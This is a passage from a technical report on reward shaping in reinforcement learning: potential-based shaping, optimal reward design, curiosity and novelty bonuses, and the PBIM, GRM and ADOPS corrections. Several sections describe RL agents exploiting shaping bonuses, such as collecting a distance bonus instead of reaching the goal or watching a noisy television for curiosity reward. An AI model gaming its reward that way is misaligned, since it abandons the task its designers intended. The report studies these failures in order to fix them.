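where t is an estimated number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through its current stage. With no flags, its score is −0.9t, and with all four it is −0.1t. This also sped up learning, as did a more carefully tuned version.

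"Distance to the goal" and "number of subgoals completed" are shaping strategies that make sense in many tasks. But to turn them into functions, Ng and colleagues needed to know where the goal was, how often a move would fail, and which flags the agent had to collect in which order.

The choice of distance measure can matter a great deal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared two distance potentials in LavaCrossing, a grid world where the agent must get past lava while seeing only a small area around itself. Agents trained with a potential based on the length of the shortest safe path to the goal learned faster than agents without shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference to learning overall and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, presumably because the straight line to the goal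 often runs through the lava. Both were potential-based, so in theory neither changed which policies were optimal. But the designer needs a map to calculate the path length, whereas the straight-line distance requires only the position of the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents with a bonus that wasn't potential-based, and none of them learned the task. Even with path distance, some agents with the smaller of the two fields of view got stuck in loops and never learned a related task called SimpleCrossing.

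### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the agent's starting estimates. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. These estimates, called Q-values, often start at zero. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. He proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, they make exactly the same updates.

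For example, suppose both agents step from 2 to 3 for the first time in the corridor with the goal at position 4. The shaped agent expected 0 and receives a shaping reward of 1.1, so its error is 1.1. The other agent expected −2, receives nothing, and enters a state it values at −1, so its error is 0.9 × (−1) − (−2), which is also 1.1. Since both agents start with matching errors and correct them in the same way, they still match after every later step.

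The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The difference therefore has no effect on an agent that chooses by comparing actions, as nearly all do. Wiewiora concluded that in tasks with a limited number of separate states, designers could skip the shaping rewards and put the potential into the initial estimates.

This result implies that a fixed potential is only a first guess about value, which the designer supplies once and the agent gradually corrects. A good guess speeds up learning, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

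The corridor with the moved goal shows how hard that can be. The old potential in effect gives the agent an estimate of 0 for position 4 and lower values for positions 1 to 3, but with the goal at position 0, all four are worth between 0.73 and 1. Suppose the agent reaches position 4 and can push against the wall there. Pushing brings no reward, but stepping away brings a penalty of 0.9, so after trying both the agent prefers to push. Only random exploration will then get it to the other end. An agent without shaping would have no reason to prefer either direction and would probably find the goal sooner.

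Wiewiora cites earlier work that found the same problem on a larger scale. If the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows much more slowly, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered.

The equivalence covers only fixed potentials, tables of estimates, and agents that choose by comparing actions. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it extends to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Designers also can't easily set a network's initial estimates to match a potential, so shaping rewards may still be the more practical way to supply a first guess in deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks.

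### Adding a constant to the potential

If shaping works like an initial estimate, its effect should depend on the estimates the agent already has. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal potential V*. The agent learned quickly when its estimates all started at or very near zero, but it failed to learn a good policy within 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1.

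Even an ideal potential, which gives the agent perfect information about the task, doesn't help much if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. With this potential, a correct step gets a reward of 0 and a wrong one gets less. If the agent initially estimates every action's value at 1, a correct step falls short of the estimate, and the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. If the initial estimate is −1, even a slightly wrong step can exceed it, so the agent may repeat whichever action it tried first.

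Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential in every state except the final ones. In a task that never ends, the theory says this makes no difference to which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, adding 10 to every score takes 1 point off the reward for each step, which comes to −10 over the whole future for every policy. But it changes which steps look like good news at the start. If r is the task's usual reward per step and Q₀ is the agent's initial estimate, the reward for each step should change by

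b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

They tested the idea with neural networks on two standard problems. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley, and it loses 1 point per step. The potential was the car's speed. If the initial estimates are near zero, the formula gives about 1 as the amount to add to each step's reward, and this setting worked best. Only 0 and 1, of the settings they tried, solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives 1 point per step, zero and negative settings did better than training without shaping. Positive settings led to scores close to zero.

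The formula for b is general, but the right value of b depends on the task's reward and on how the learning algorithm starts. A potential that worked well in one set-up could fail in another, even if its scores were still accurate.

The same discounting can penalise an agent for making progress in small steps. If the scores are positive, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the score by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current level. With γ = 0.99 and a current score of 50, the score has to rise by about 0.5, and any smaller improvement is penalised. Müller and Kudenko show that no smoothly varying potential avoids such errors entirely.

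### Tests on simulated robots

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The robot's basic reward was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The team added shaping terms for staying upright, keeping the body about 0.6 metres off the ground, and keeping the legs symmetrical. One group of agents received these terms as direct rewards on every step. For another group, the team used the same formulas as potentials, so the agents earned shaping reward only for increasing their values.

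Over ten training runs each, the agents with potential-based shaping and those with direct rewards ended up running about as well as agents with no shaping, though the unshaped agents turned their legs inward and often fell in fast turns. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Its main advantage was that it was easier to tune. When the team varied the weight of each piece of advice from a tenth to ten times its chosen value, the potential-based agents barely changed, while the agents with direct rewards increasingly followed the advice at the expense of running. For example, a strong reward for staying upright made them run worse, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

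The theorem would lead us to expect this, because a larger weight on a potential doesn't change the best policy. However, training was unstable with the usual discount factor in the shaping term, so the team set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the algorithm. Strictly speaking, this gives up the guarantee. The small-steps problem probably explains why the change helped, since the robot chose new actions 100 times a second and could improve only a little each time.

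Potential-based shaping did much worse in the 29 robot tasks that Lee and colleagues used. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant acting at random and 1 meant doing as well as an agent trained only on the experts' heuristic reward. Agents trained only on the task reward scored 0.17, while those that also received potential-based shaping scored 0.02. Adding the heuristic reward directly to the task reward gave 0.84.

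Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice". That conclusion seems wrong. The theorem concerns the best policy, and an agent that scores 0.02 has not found it. The result shows that learning was slow or got stuck, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

The comparison may also be unfair to potential-based shaping. Lee and colleagues used each heuristic reward directly as a potential, but the experts had written those rewards for the agent to collect on every step, not as estimates of long-term value. Jeon and colleagues did the same with their three pieces of advice and got good results, but their robot already received a useful reward on every step, while many of Lee and colleagues' robots received no reward until they succeeded. The 0.02 is therefore strong evidence against converting existing rewards into potentials for tasks with sparse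 rewards, but weaker evidence against potentials designed as estimates of value.

Lee and colleagues propose a different safeguard, HEPO, which trains two policies at once. One learns from the heuristic reward alone, and the other learns from both the heuristic and task rewards but must do at least as well on the task as the first. If the second policy falls behind, the algorithm gives the task reward more weight, and if it is ahead, the algorithm lowers that weight. This automatic adjustment replaces the hand-tuned weight λ. HEPO scored 1.13 on the 29 tasks, so it improved on the experts' rewards, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

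They also tested HEPO with rewards that twelve non-expert graduate students had written for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. A score of 1 meant doing as well as with the experts' reward. HEPO averaged 0.94, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training on the students' rewards and 0 for potential-based shaping. Like the potential-based form, HEPO's constraint applies to any task but relies on someone else to supply knowledge of the task. Two of the students had put the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and HEPO also scored zero with those two rewards.

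## The case for general shaping rules and the objections to it

Potential-based shaping and HEPO both rely on a designer who can say what progress looks like in the task. Designers often use the same few ideas, even in very different tasks, so some of this knowledge may be reusable.

### Five strategies that recur

- Reward nearness to the goal. In Acrobot, a standard test problem, the agent swings a hanging two-part arm and has to raise its tip above a line. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, rewarded the agent for the height of the tip.
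- Reward subgoals. In the grid with four flags, Ng and colleagues raised the agent's potential each time it collected one.
- Penalise states known to be risky. Lidayan and colleagues mention a ball-dribbling robot that loses reward when its joints go past their permitted angles.
- Raise the standard gradually. In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the agent for improving on its own record distance from the bottom of the valley, so each new reward took a longer climb.
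- Withdraw help as skill grows. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, gave an agent a bonus for trying an action that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tries. After 100 tries, the bonus is about a tenth of its original size. Strictly speaking, this tracks experience and not skill, but the two usually grow together.

The case for turning these strategies into general rules starts from the fact that they recur and can each be stated without naming a task. A University of Queensland textbook, for example, suggests nudging an agent towards a reward of +1 and away from a reward of −1. If a common mechanism explains why the strategies work, a designer can expect them to work wherever that mechanism operates, and would have to work out only the numbers for each task.

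Recurrence alone is weak evidence for general rules, because designers read each other's papers and mostly publish the shaping that worked. The argument therefore depends mainly on the mechanism.

Few people would claim that the numerical values used in shaping carry over from one task to another. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that learning speed depends on both the idea behind a potential and its scale, and that designers need extra training runs to settle either. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat say in *Reward function and initial values* that there are no precise rules for choosing rewards and initial value estimates. Their guidance covers only tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible.

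### Getting feedback sooner

One candidate for the common mechanism is the reward horizon, which Konidaris and colleagues also used to explain shaping. Laud and DeJong (2003) define it exactly in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. A task has a reward horizon of H if an agent that considers only the rewards from the next H steps can still work out the best next action in every state that the optimal policy might visit. Laud and DeJong call these states the critical region. The rewards also have to be clear enough, because if the returns from two plans vary a lot by chance and their averages are close, the agent will need a great many tries to tell which plan is better.

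In the earlier task of ten choices with four options each, the agent has to compare over a million sequences. If the designer adds a bonus after every fifth correct choice, the horizon drops from ten to five, and the agent has to compare only 1,024 sequences to find the right first action. A bonus after every second correct choice reduces the number to 16, and a bonus after every correct choice reduces it to 4.

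Laud and DeJong wrote an algorithm that tries every plan of length H from the current state until it can tell which is best, records that plan's first action, and moves on to the next state. They proved that the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region. The total number of states makes no difference, so adding states that the best policy never visits would not slow the algorithm down.

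Unlike ordinary learning algorithms, this one has to know H in advance. Laud and DeJong therefore also tested Q-learning, on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping function that had already worked well, but varied how often the agent received shaping rewards. In some runs it got one after every action, and in others the average for the last 5 or 15 actions.

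| When the shaping reward arrived | Episodes before the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that shorter horizons also led to faster learning in a grid world with random moves. The results follow the order the theory predicts, but the effect is far from exponential, probably because Q-learning passes its estimates back from state to state and doesn't have to compare whole plans. Delay may not explain the whole difference, because longer intervals also made the advice less precise by giving the agent one average for several actions.

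Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) also looked for principles of good reward design. They recommend rewards that make the best action easy to tell from the others and that reduce how far ahead the agent has to look. These two recommendations closely match the two parts of Laud and DeJong's definition.

The reward horizon explains why rewarding subgoals and nearness to the goal should help, since both bring feedback closer to the action that earned it. Raising the standard gradually has a similar effect because it keeps the next reward close to what the agent can already do. The reward horizon is less useful for explaining why a designer should withdraw help later.

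### Ruling out parts of the task

Shaping can also keep an agent from exploring unhelpful areas. Gupta and colleagues studied this with an agent that explores systematically by adding a bonus to its estimate of each action's value. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. Without shaping, such an agent may have to explore nearly all of a maze, including dead ends.

Gupta and colleagues then gave the agent a rough guess, Ṽ(s), at the optimal value V*(s) of each state. They also gave it a number β, at least 1, that limits how far the guess can fall short:

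V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

This puts a ceiling on the estimated value of each state, and the agent lowers any estimate above it. Suppose the agent is at a fork where the best plan is to go right, which is worth 0.9. The guess for the state on the left is 0.2. If β is 1.5, the ceiling for that state is 0.3, so the agent soon stops going left and never explores the states it can reach only from there. If β is 5, the ceiling is 1.0, so the agent has to explore the left side to learn that going right is better.

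They measured learning by regret, the total reward the agent misses during training compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the start. The main term in their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of states that the guess fails to rule out, rather than the square root of the number of all states, as it does for the same algorithm without shaping. If the guess rules out half of a maze's states, this change alone cuts the main term by about 30%. The guess can also allow smaller exploration bonuses, which reduces the bound further.

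In simulated mazes, the gain depended on how much exploration could be ruled out. It was large in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was on one side, but much smaller when the agent started at one end, because all exploration led in the same direction anyway. Poor guesses did little harm in an open grid until they became very poor, but did more harm in corridors with only a few paths to the goal.

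These results explain why shaping can help, but not how to design good shaping. Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by randomly distorting the true optimal values. Their algorithm also uses the guess to scale bonuses and cap estimates instead of adding a fixed shaping term to the reward, so the limit on regret doesn't automatically apply to ordinary shaping.

Even so, the mechanism is a good reason to take general strategies seriously, because getting feedback sooner and skipping some states are useful in driving, grasping and mazes alike. But the feedback has to be right, and the skipped states must not matter to the task.

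### Someone has to define nearness

The rule "reward nearness to the goal" does not specify how to measure nearness. In Mountain Car, the obvious measure, distance to the flag at the top of the hill, would penalise the move the agent most needs to learn, which is driving up the opposite slope to build the momentum needed to reach the flag. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as their potential, and Lidayan and colleagues used its distance from the bottom of the valley in either direction. Neither measures nearness to the flag, and a designer has to know something about Mountain Car to think of them.

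Even a sensible measure can fail if the agent is rewarded for it directly. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the agent for the car's current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. When they rewarded only new record distances, the agent reached the flag sooner than it did without shaping.

One reply is that a program can work out the measure. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) produce potentials automatically from abstractions, which are simplified versions of a task. For example, a floor plan that shows a building's rooms but not its furniture is an abstraction. A program could count the rooms between the robot and the exit and use that number as a rough measure of nearness.

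The measure also doesn't have to be exact. Gupta and colleagues' agent still learned faster with distorted values, and Ng and colleagues' agent did so with only half of the estimated potential.

These replies work reasonably well for tasks that come with something like a floor plan. A plan is still needed, but it is often easier to get than a good potential function, and one procedure for turning plans into potential functions could serve many buildings. The procedure would then be general, even though each building would have its own shaping function.

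### No rule helps on every task

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is 5 steps away at one end. If the agent goes left first, it needs 5 steps when the goal is on the left and 15 when it is on the right. If both positions are equally likely, the average is 10 steps, the same as for going right first. A shaping term that favours going left over going right would save 10 steps in half of these tasks and add 10 in the other half.

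More generally, advice that steers an agent towards the goal in one task will steer it away from the goal in some other possible task. Gupta and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the task, even the best general exploration method has to visit every state at least once in the worst case.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because a rule can help a great deal if the tasks have something in common, even when it doesn't help on all of them. For example, if the goal is on the left in nine tasks out of ten, going left first takes 6 steps on average and going right first takes 14.

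Some rules also help without favouring either side. An agent that steps left or right at random in this corridor, turning round whenever it reaches the closed end, needs 75 steps on average to find the goal. If it follows the rule "keep going until you reach an end", it needs 10. This rule doesn't specify which end has the goal, but it assumes that the closed end is harmless, so it would work badly in corridors with a cliff at one end.

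Penalties for surprise have the same limitation. Lidayan and colleagues explain that penalising unpredictable events suits dangerous environments, where the unexpected is often harmful. In safe environments, the same penalty discourages the agent from exploring. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of environment the agent is likely to meet.

A general shaping rule therefore has to be general over some task distribution, meaning a range of tasks and the probability of each. This restriction seems reasonable, since nobody needs a robot that can learn every mathematically possible task.

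### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the best reward in terms of the task distribution. They were interested in how evolution might have shaped the rewards that animals feel, so they called the agent's score its "fitness". In this report's terms, that score comes from the task reward.

Choose an agent, a task distribution and a set of reward functions to search. Give the agent one of these functions, r, and let it learn for a whole lifetime in a task from the distribution. Then score its history, h, by what it achieved on the task, however much of r it collected. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

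r* = arg max over r of E[score(h)]

E is the average over the tasks and over the chance events in each lifetime. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem. r* may look nothing like the task reward R, but the designer still judges the agent by the task, so the difference r* − R acts as a shaping term.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the search includes the plain task reward, so by definition an agent with the optimal reward does at least as well on average as the same agent with the plain one. Unlike policy invariance, this guarantee accounts for learning speed, because every step of the agent's lifetime counts towards the score.

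Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in an earlier version of the Hungry Thirsty grid that Booth and colleagues used. Eating, drinking and scoring worked in the same way, but food and water were in randomly chosen corners, and a lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which depended only on hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
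| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the important difference is between −0.05 and −0.01, a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best function based on hunger alone penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

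The reward function encoded what all the tasks had in common, that the agent must drink in order to eat, while the agent had to learn where the food and water were. This split is a good model for general shaping. One set of four numbers also did well on average across the different layouts, which suggests that the failures Booth and colleagues found when the food moved were not inevitable.

In another experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step before the food escaped. The team searched 54,000 reward functions in two versions of the task. In the first, the boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps, while in the second, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half. In both versions, the best reward function favoured opening boxes, although this earned no points. In the second version, agents with that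 reward practised opening boxes before there was any food and started eating efficiently as soon as it appeared.

This is better evidence for general strategies than the habits of human designers, because an automatic search found "reward subgoals" among a large set of alternatives. However, the researchers had let rewards depend on the state of the boxes partly so that the search could find rewards of this kind. The strategy stayed the same in both versions while the reward values changed, as we would expect if the argument for general rules is right. For example, a hungry agent that had just opened one box while the other was closed received 0.1 in the first version and −0.01 in the second, which was still above the usual −0.05 for being hungry in that version.

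However, the search requires a lot of computation. Running each of the 3,240 reward functions in Hungry Thirsty for one lifetime takes 243 million steps in total, and the researchers needed many lifetimes to estimate each average. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a less computationally demanding approach that adjusts the reward gradually while the agent learns.

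### The best reward depends on the learner

The definition of r* includes the agent as well as the tasks, so a different agent may need a different reward. In Hungry Thirsty, a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this was because the agent's estimates started near zero, which is optimistic enough to encourage exploration only if most steps bring a negative reward. An agent with different starting estimates might not have needed negative rewards.

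Sorg and colleagues studied the agent's limits in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Each time the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent chose its actions by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm could be up to eight steps away. An agent that planned only three steps ahead often found no reward in any direction and moved at random.

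They added a bonus for actions that the agent hadn't taken recently in its current state, which made it search the corridors more systematically. For each planning depth, they looked for the best balance between this bonus and the reward for eating. The bonus didn't help agents that planned no steps ahead, because they couldn't use any reward, or agents that planned eight or more steps ahead, because they could always find the worm by planning. At depths in between, it helped a great deal, and in some cases was worth as much as planning two steps further ahead.

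The same bonus also helped with a different limitation. In a second experiment, the agent could plan as far ahead as it needed but could see the worm only when they were both on the same square. With the plain task reward, it ate about 9 worms per million steps, far fewer than the 6,000 that an agent moving at random would eat. With the bonus, it ate about 74,500. An agent that could keep track of where it had already looked ate about 115,000.

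Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would do best with the plain task reward. If so, shaping compensates for a particular learner's limits, and a rule that helps today's learners may not help less limited ones.

This objection is harder to answer than the other two, but it leaves room for general rules, because different tasks can expose the same weakness in a learner. Sorg and colleagues gave an agent a faulty model of the world and tested it in two more grids. One contained a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. The other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm, an effect its model couldn't represent properly. With the plain task reward, the agent kept trying to get through the dark room or past the fan, when walking round would have been better.

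They searched for the best reward function in each grid, and both searches produced a penalty for going where the model made errors. They then rounded the numbers and used the same reward function in both grids. The agent achieved 99% of a near-optimal agent's score in the first grid and 97% in the second, compared with 15% and 41% under the plain task reward.

In this case even the numbers carried over, but only between two small worlds with the same learner, each with a single trouble spot that the agent could easily avoid. If the only way to the worm had led through the dark room, a penalty for entering the room could have stopped the agent from eating.

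The height reward in Acrobot was similarly robust to changes in the learner. Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the agent divided up the arm's angles and speeds. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 at every setting. It helped at all but the coarsest setting, where the agent's representation of the arm was too crude for it to use the height.

A shaping rule can therefore be general, but only for a particular distribution of tasks and kind of learner. Penalising agents for entering places where their predictions fail is a good general rule if their models are faulty and they can avoid those places. The rule may work badly for an agent that can still improve its model or has to pass through such places to reach the goal.

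## Two candidate general rules: reward novelty and reward progress

In their dark-room and fan experiments, Sorg and colleagues penalised agents for going where the agents' models made errors. Many researchers instead reward agents for going to such places, because an agent that can't yet predict what will happen in a place probably has something to learn from it. This is one version of a general rule, "reward novelty". Another general rule, "reward progress", gives the agent extra reward whenever its estimated chance of success goes up.

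Neither rule uses task-specific details such as lanes, grippers or flags, so a program can apply them without anyone designing a reward for the task. Both depend on what the agent has experienced so far, and Bahrpeyma treats them as two families of dynamic shaping.

### Measuring novelty

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus can be 1/n(s) or, to shrink more slowly, 1/√n(s), like Gupta and colleagues' bonus for trying an action. This works in a small grid, but in a video game the agent may never see the same screen twice. Some researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens.

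Another measure is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what will follow each action, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. The errors usually shrink as the agent gains experience of a place, and the bonus shrinks with them. This kind of bonus is often called curiosity.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a curiosity bonus alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. In 75% of the Atari games, agents trained with the better of two versions of the bonus scored more points than an agent acting at random. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained this way discovered 11 levels.

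These results may be due in large part to how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games so that players who look for something new also make progress. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a third measure, random network distillation (RND), which uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and converts each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists. The second network can match the first well only for screens similar to those it has trained on, so a large difference suggests that the screen is new.

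The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Agents with the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents without it and 4,753 for an average human. The bonus also helped greatly in *Venture*, where agents without it scored nothing. It made little difference in *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* agents found no positive reward with or without it.

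### The noisy television

A prediction can be wrong because the agent has little experience of a place or because the outcome is random, and more experience reduces only the first kind of error. A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction errors can therefore get stuck in front of a television showing random images. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

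In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents given only this reward never found it, while agents also given a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became far slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

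Randomness can have the same effect without a television. The version of *Montezuma's Revenge* in the RND study sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't know whether its next step would take it through. Agents given a bonus for failing to predict the next screen ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged only 400 points.

RND should be less vulnerable because its fixed network always produces the same numbers for the same screen, but a television can keep showing new pictures. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents in a maze carried a television they could watch at any time. An agent with no bonus had no reason to watch, but the RND agent received its largest bonuses for watching, presumably because it had seen few pictures like the latest one.

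Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, the agents often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The team tentatively suggested that they did this because such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. An agent watching static would then earn nothing, because its predictions never improve. Burda and colleagues say, however, that such measures tend to need a lot of computation and to be hard to use at scale. Visit counts have reliably avoided the problem in small grid worlds, but they are impractical in tasks with very many states.

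### How a lasting bonus changes the best policy

Suppose a goal worth 1 point is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, so going there is worth about 0.82 now. A television that gives a bonus of 0.01 on every step forever is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, so the best policy is to watch it. Better learning won't solve this, because an agent that watches television is maximising its reward.

A bonus based on lifetime counts avoids this in the long run because it fades towards zero. But some methods restart the counts in every episode, so the bonus never goes away.

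Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, studied such a bonus in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. The bonus was α/n(s), where n(s) counted visits within the current episode. Suppose the agent could collect the goal reward now, but has visited its current square n times and can earn more bonuses by waiting there. Waiting t steps pays if

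1 − γ^t < α × [1/(n+1) + γ/(n+2) + … + γ^(t−1)/(n+t)]

The left side is what the agent loses by reaching the goal later, and the right side is what it gains in bonuses.

With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, each step of waiting reduces the value of reaching the goal by about 0.005. After the agent first reaches the square, the next four bonuses for staying there are 0.0125, 0.0083, 0.0063 and 0.005, so it should wait three steps before going to the goal. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, each step of waiting reduces that value by 0.01 and adds a bonus of at most 0.0025, so the agent should never wait.

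With the larger bonus, trained agents took 62 steps on average to finish, while the best method in the same setting took about 36. But agents with no bonus failed to learn the task, so it would be useful to have a way to keep the bonus's help with learning without making the final behaviour worse.

### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed paying the bonuses as usual and subtracting them all at the end of the episode. If an episode has N steps, numbered 0 to N − 1, and the bonus on step n is F_n, the shaping term on the last step is

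−[F_0/γ^(N−1) + F_1/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

The divisions make up for discounting. For example, if γ is 0.99, the agent loses 1.11 points at the end of the episode for a bonus of 1 that it received ten steps earlier. When discounted back to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the final penalty cancel exactly, whatever the agent does. The method is called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) because its shaping terms can be written as differences in a potential.

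Forbes and colleagues argue that a bonus can help even if a later deduction always cancels it, because the agent gets the bonus immediately but takes a long time to learn about the deduction. In the meantime, the bonus encourages it to explore. Most shaping tries to shorten the reward horizon, whereas this method deliberately gives the deduction a long one.

PBIM keeps the best policies unchanged as long as episodes end and a bonus does not depend on what the agent does after receiving it. The second condition holds for most novelty bonuses but not for empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in situations where its actions have a lot of influence over what happens next.

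If all the bonuses are positive, repaying them gives the agent a large penalty at the end of each episode. The agent may then learn that the states near the end are bad, even though the goal is there. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each one, so that bonuses and repayment both average about zero. In DoorKey with the larger bonus, this version learned about five times as fast as the ordinary bonus and finished in 51 steps on average. Without the subtraction, the agent never learned the task.

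A later method from the group, generalized reward matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when the agent pays the bonus back. It has to pay back each bonus exactly once, possibly in instalments, and never before receiving it. In the simplest version, repayment comes D steps later:

F′_t = F_t − F_(t−D)/γ^D

The method cancels any remaining bonuses on the last step of the episode. If D is zero, it cancels each bonus immediately, and if D is longer than the episode, it is the same as PBIM. With D = 10, the DoorKey agent finished in 38 steps and learned as quickly as with PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based shaping term that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

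### Why the repairs failed in a long game

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried these methods with the RND bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. PBIM scored nothing. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and PBIM has to divide a bonus from the first step by 0.99 to the power of about 4,500, which makes the repayment around 10^19 times as large as the bonus. After penalties of that size, the agent learned to stand still.

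GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but still ended up significantly below the ordinary RND bonus. The team also tried policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which gradually reduces the weight on the bonus to zero, in this case by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

The three methods keep the best policies unchanged by making the bonus cancel out or disappear. Forbes and colleagues point out that this is stricter than necessary, since a bonus can favour one action over another without changing which is best. Suppose going to the goal is worth 0.9 in task reward and watching television is worth 0. If the television's bonuses total 0.5, the goal is still better and the bonuses can stay. If they total 1, reducing them to just under 0.9 is enough.

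This is roughly how their new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), works. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. ADOPS changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the agent's current behaviour, or a good action look worse, and then only by enough to prevent this. It doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions.

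However, the guarantee also requires accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. Value estimates are poor early in training, so the team also tested a version called ADOPES, which introduces the corrections gradually.

All three versions tested scored higher than the ordinary RND bonus, but only ADOPES did so by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because it comes from one game and three versions were tried. The evidence against PBIM is stronger than its single run per variant would suggest, because the amount it subtracts to offset earlier bonuses follows directly from its formula.

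ADOPS also makes the novelty bonus less independent of the task, because the agent needs to know something about where the task reward is to decide which bonuses are harmful.

### Rewarding a rise in the agent's own estimate

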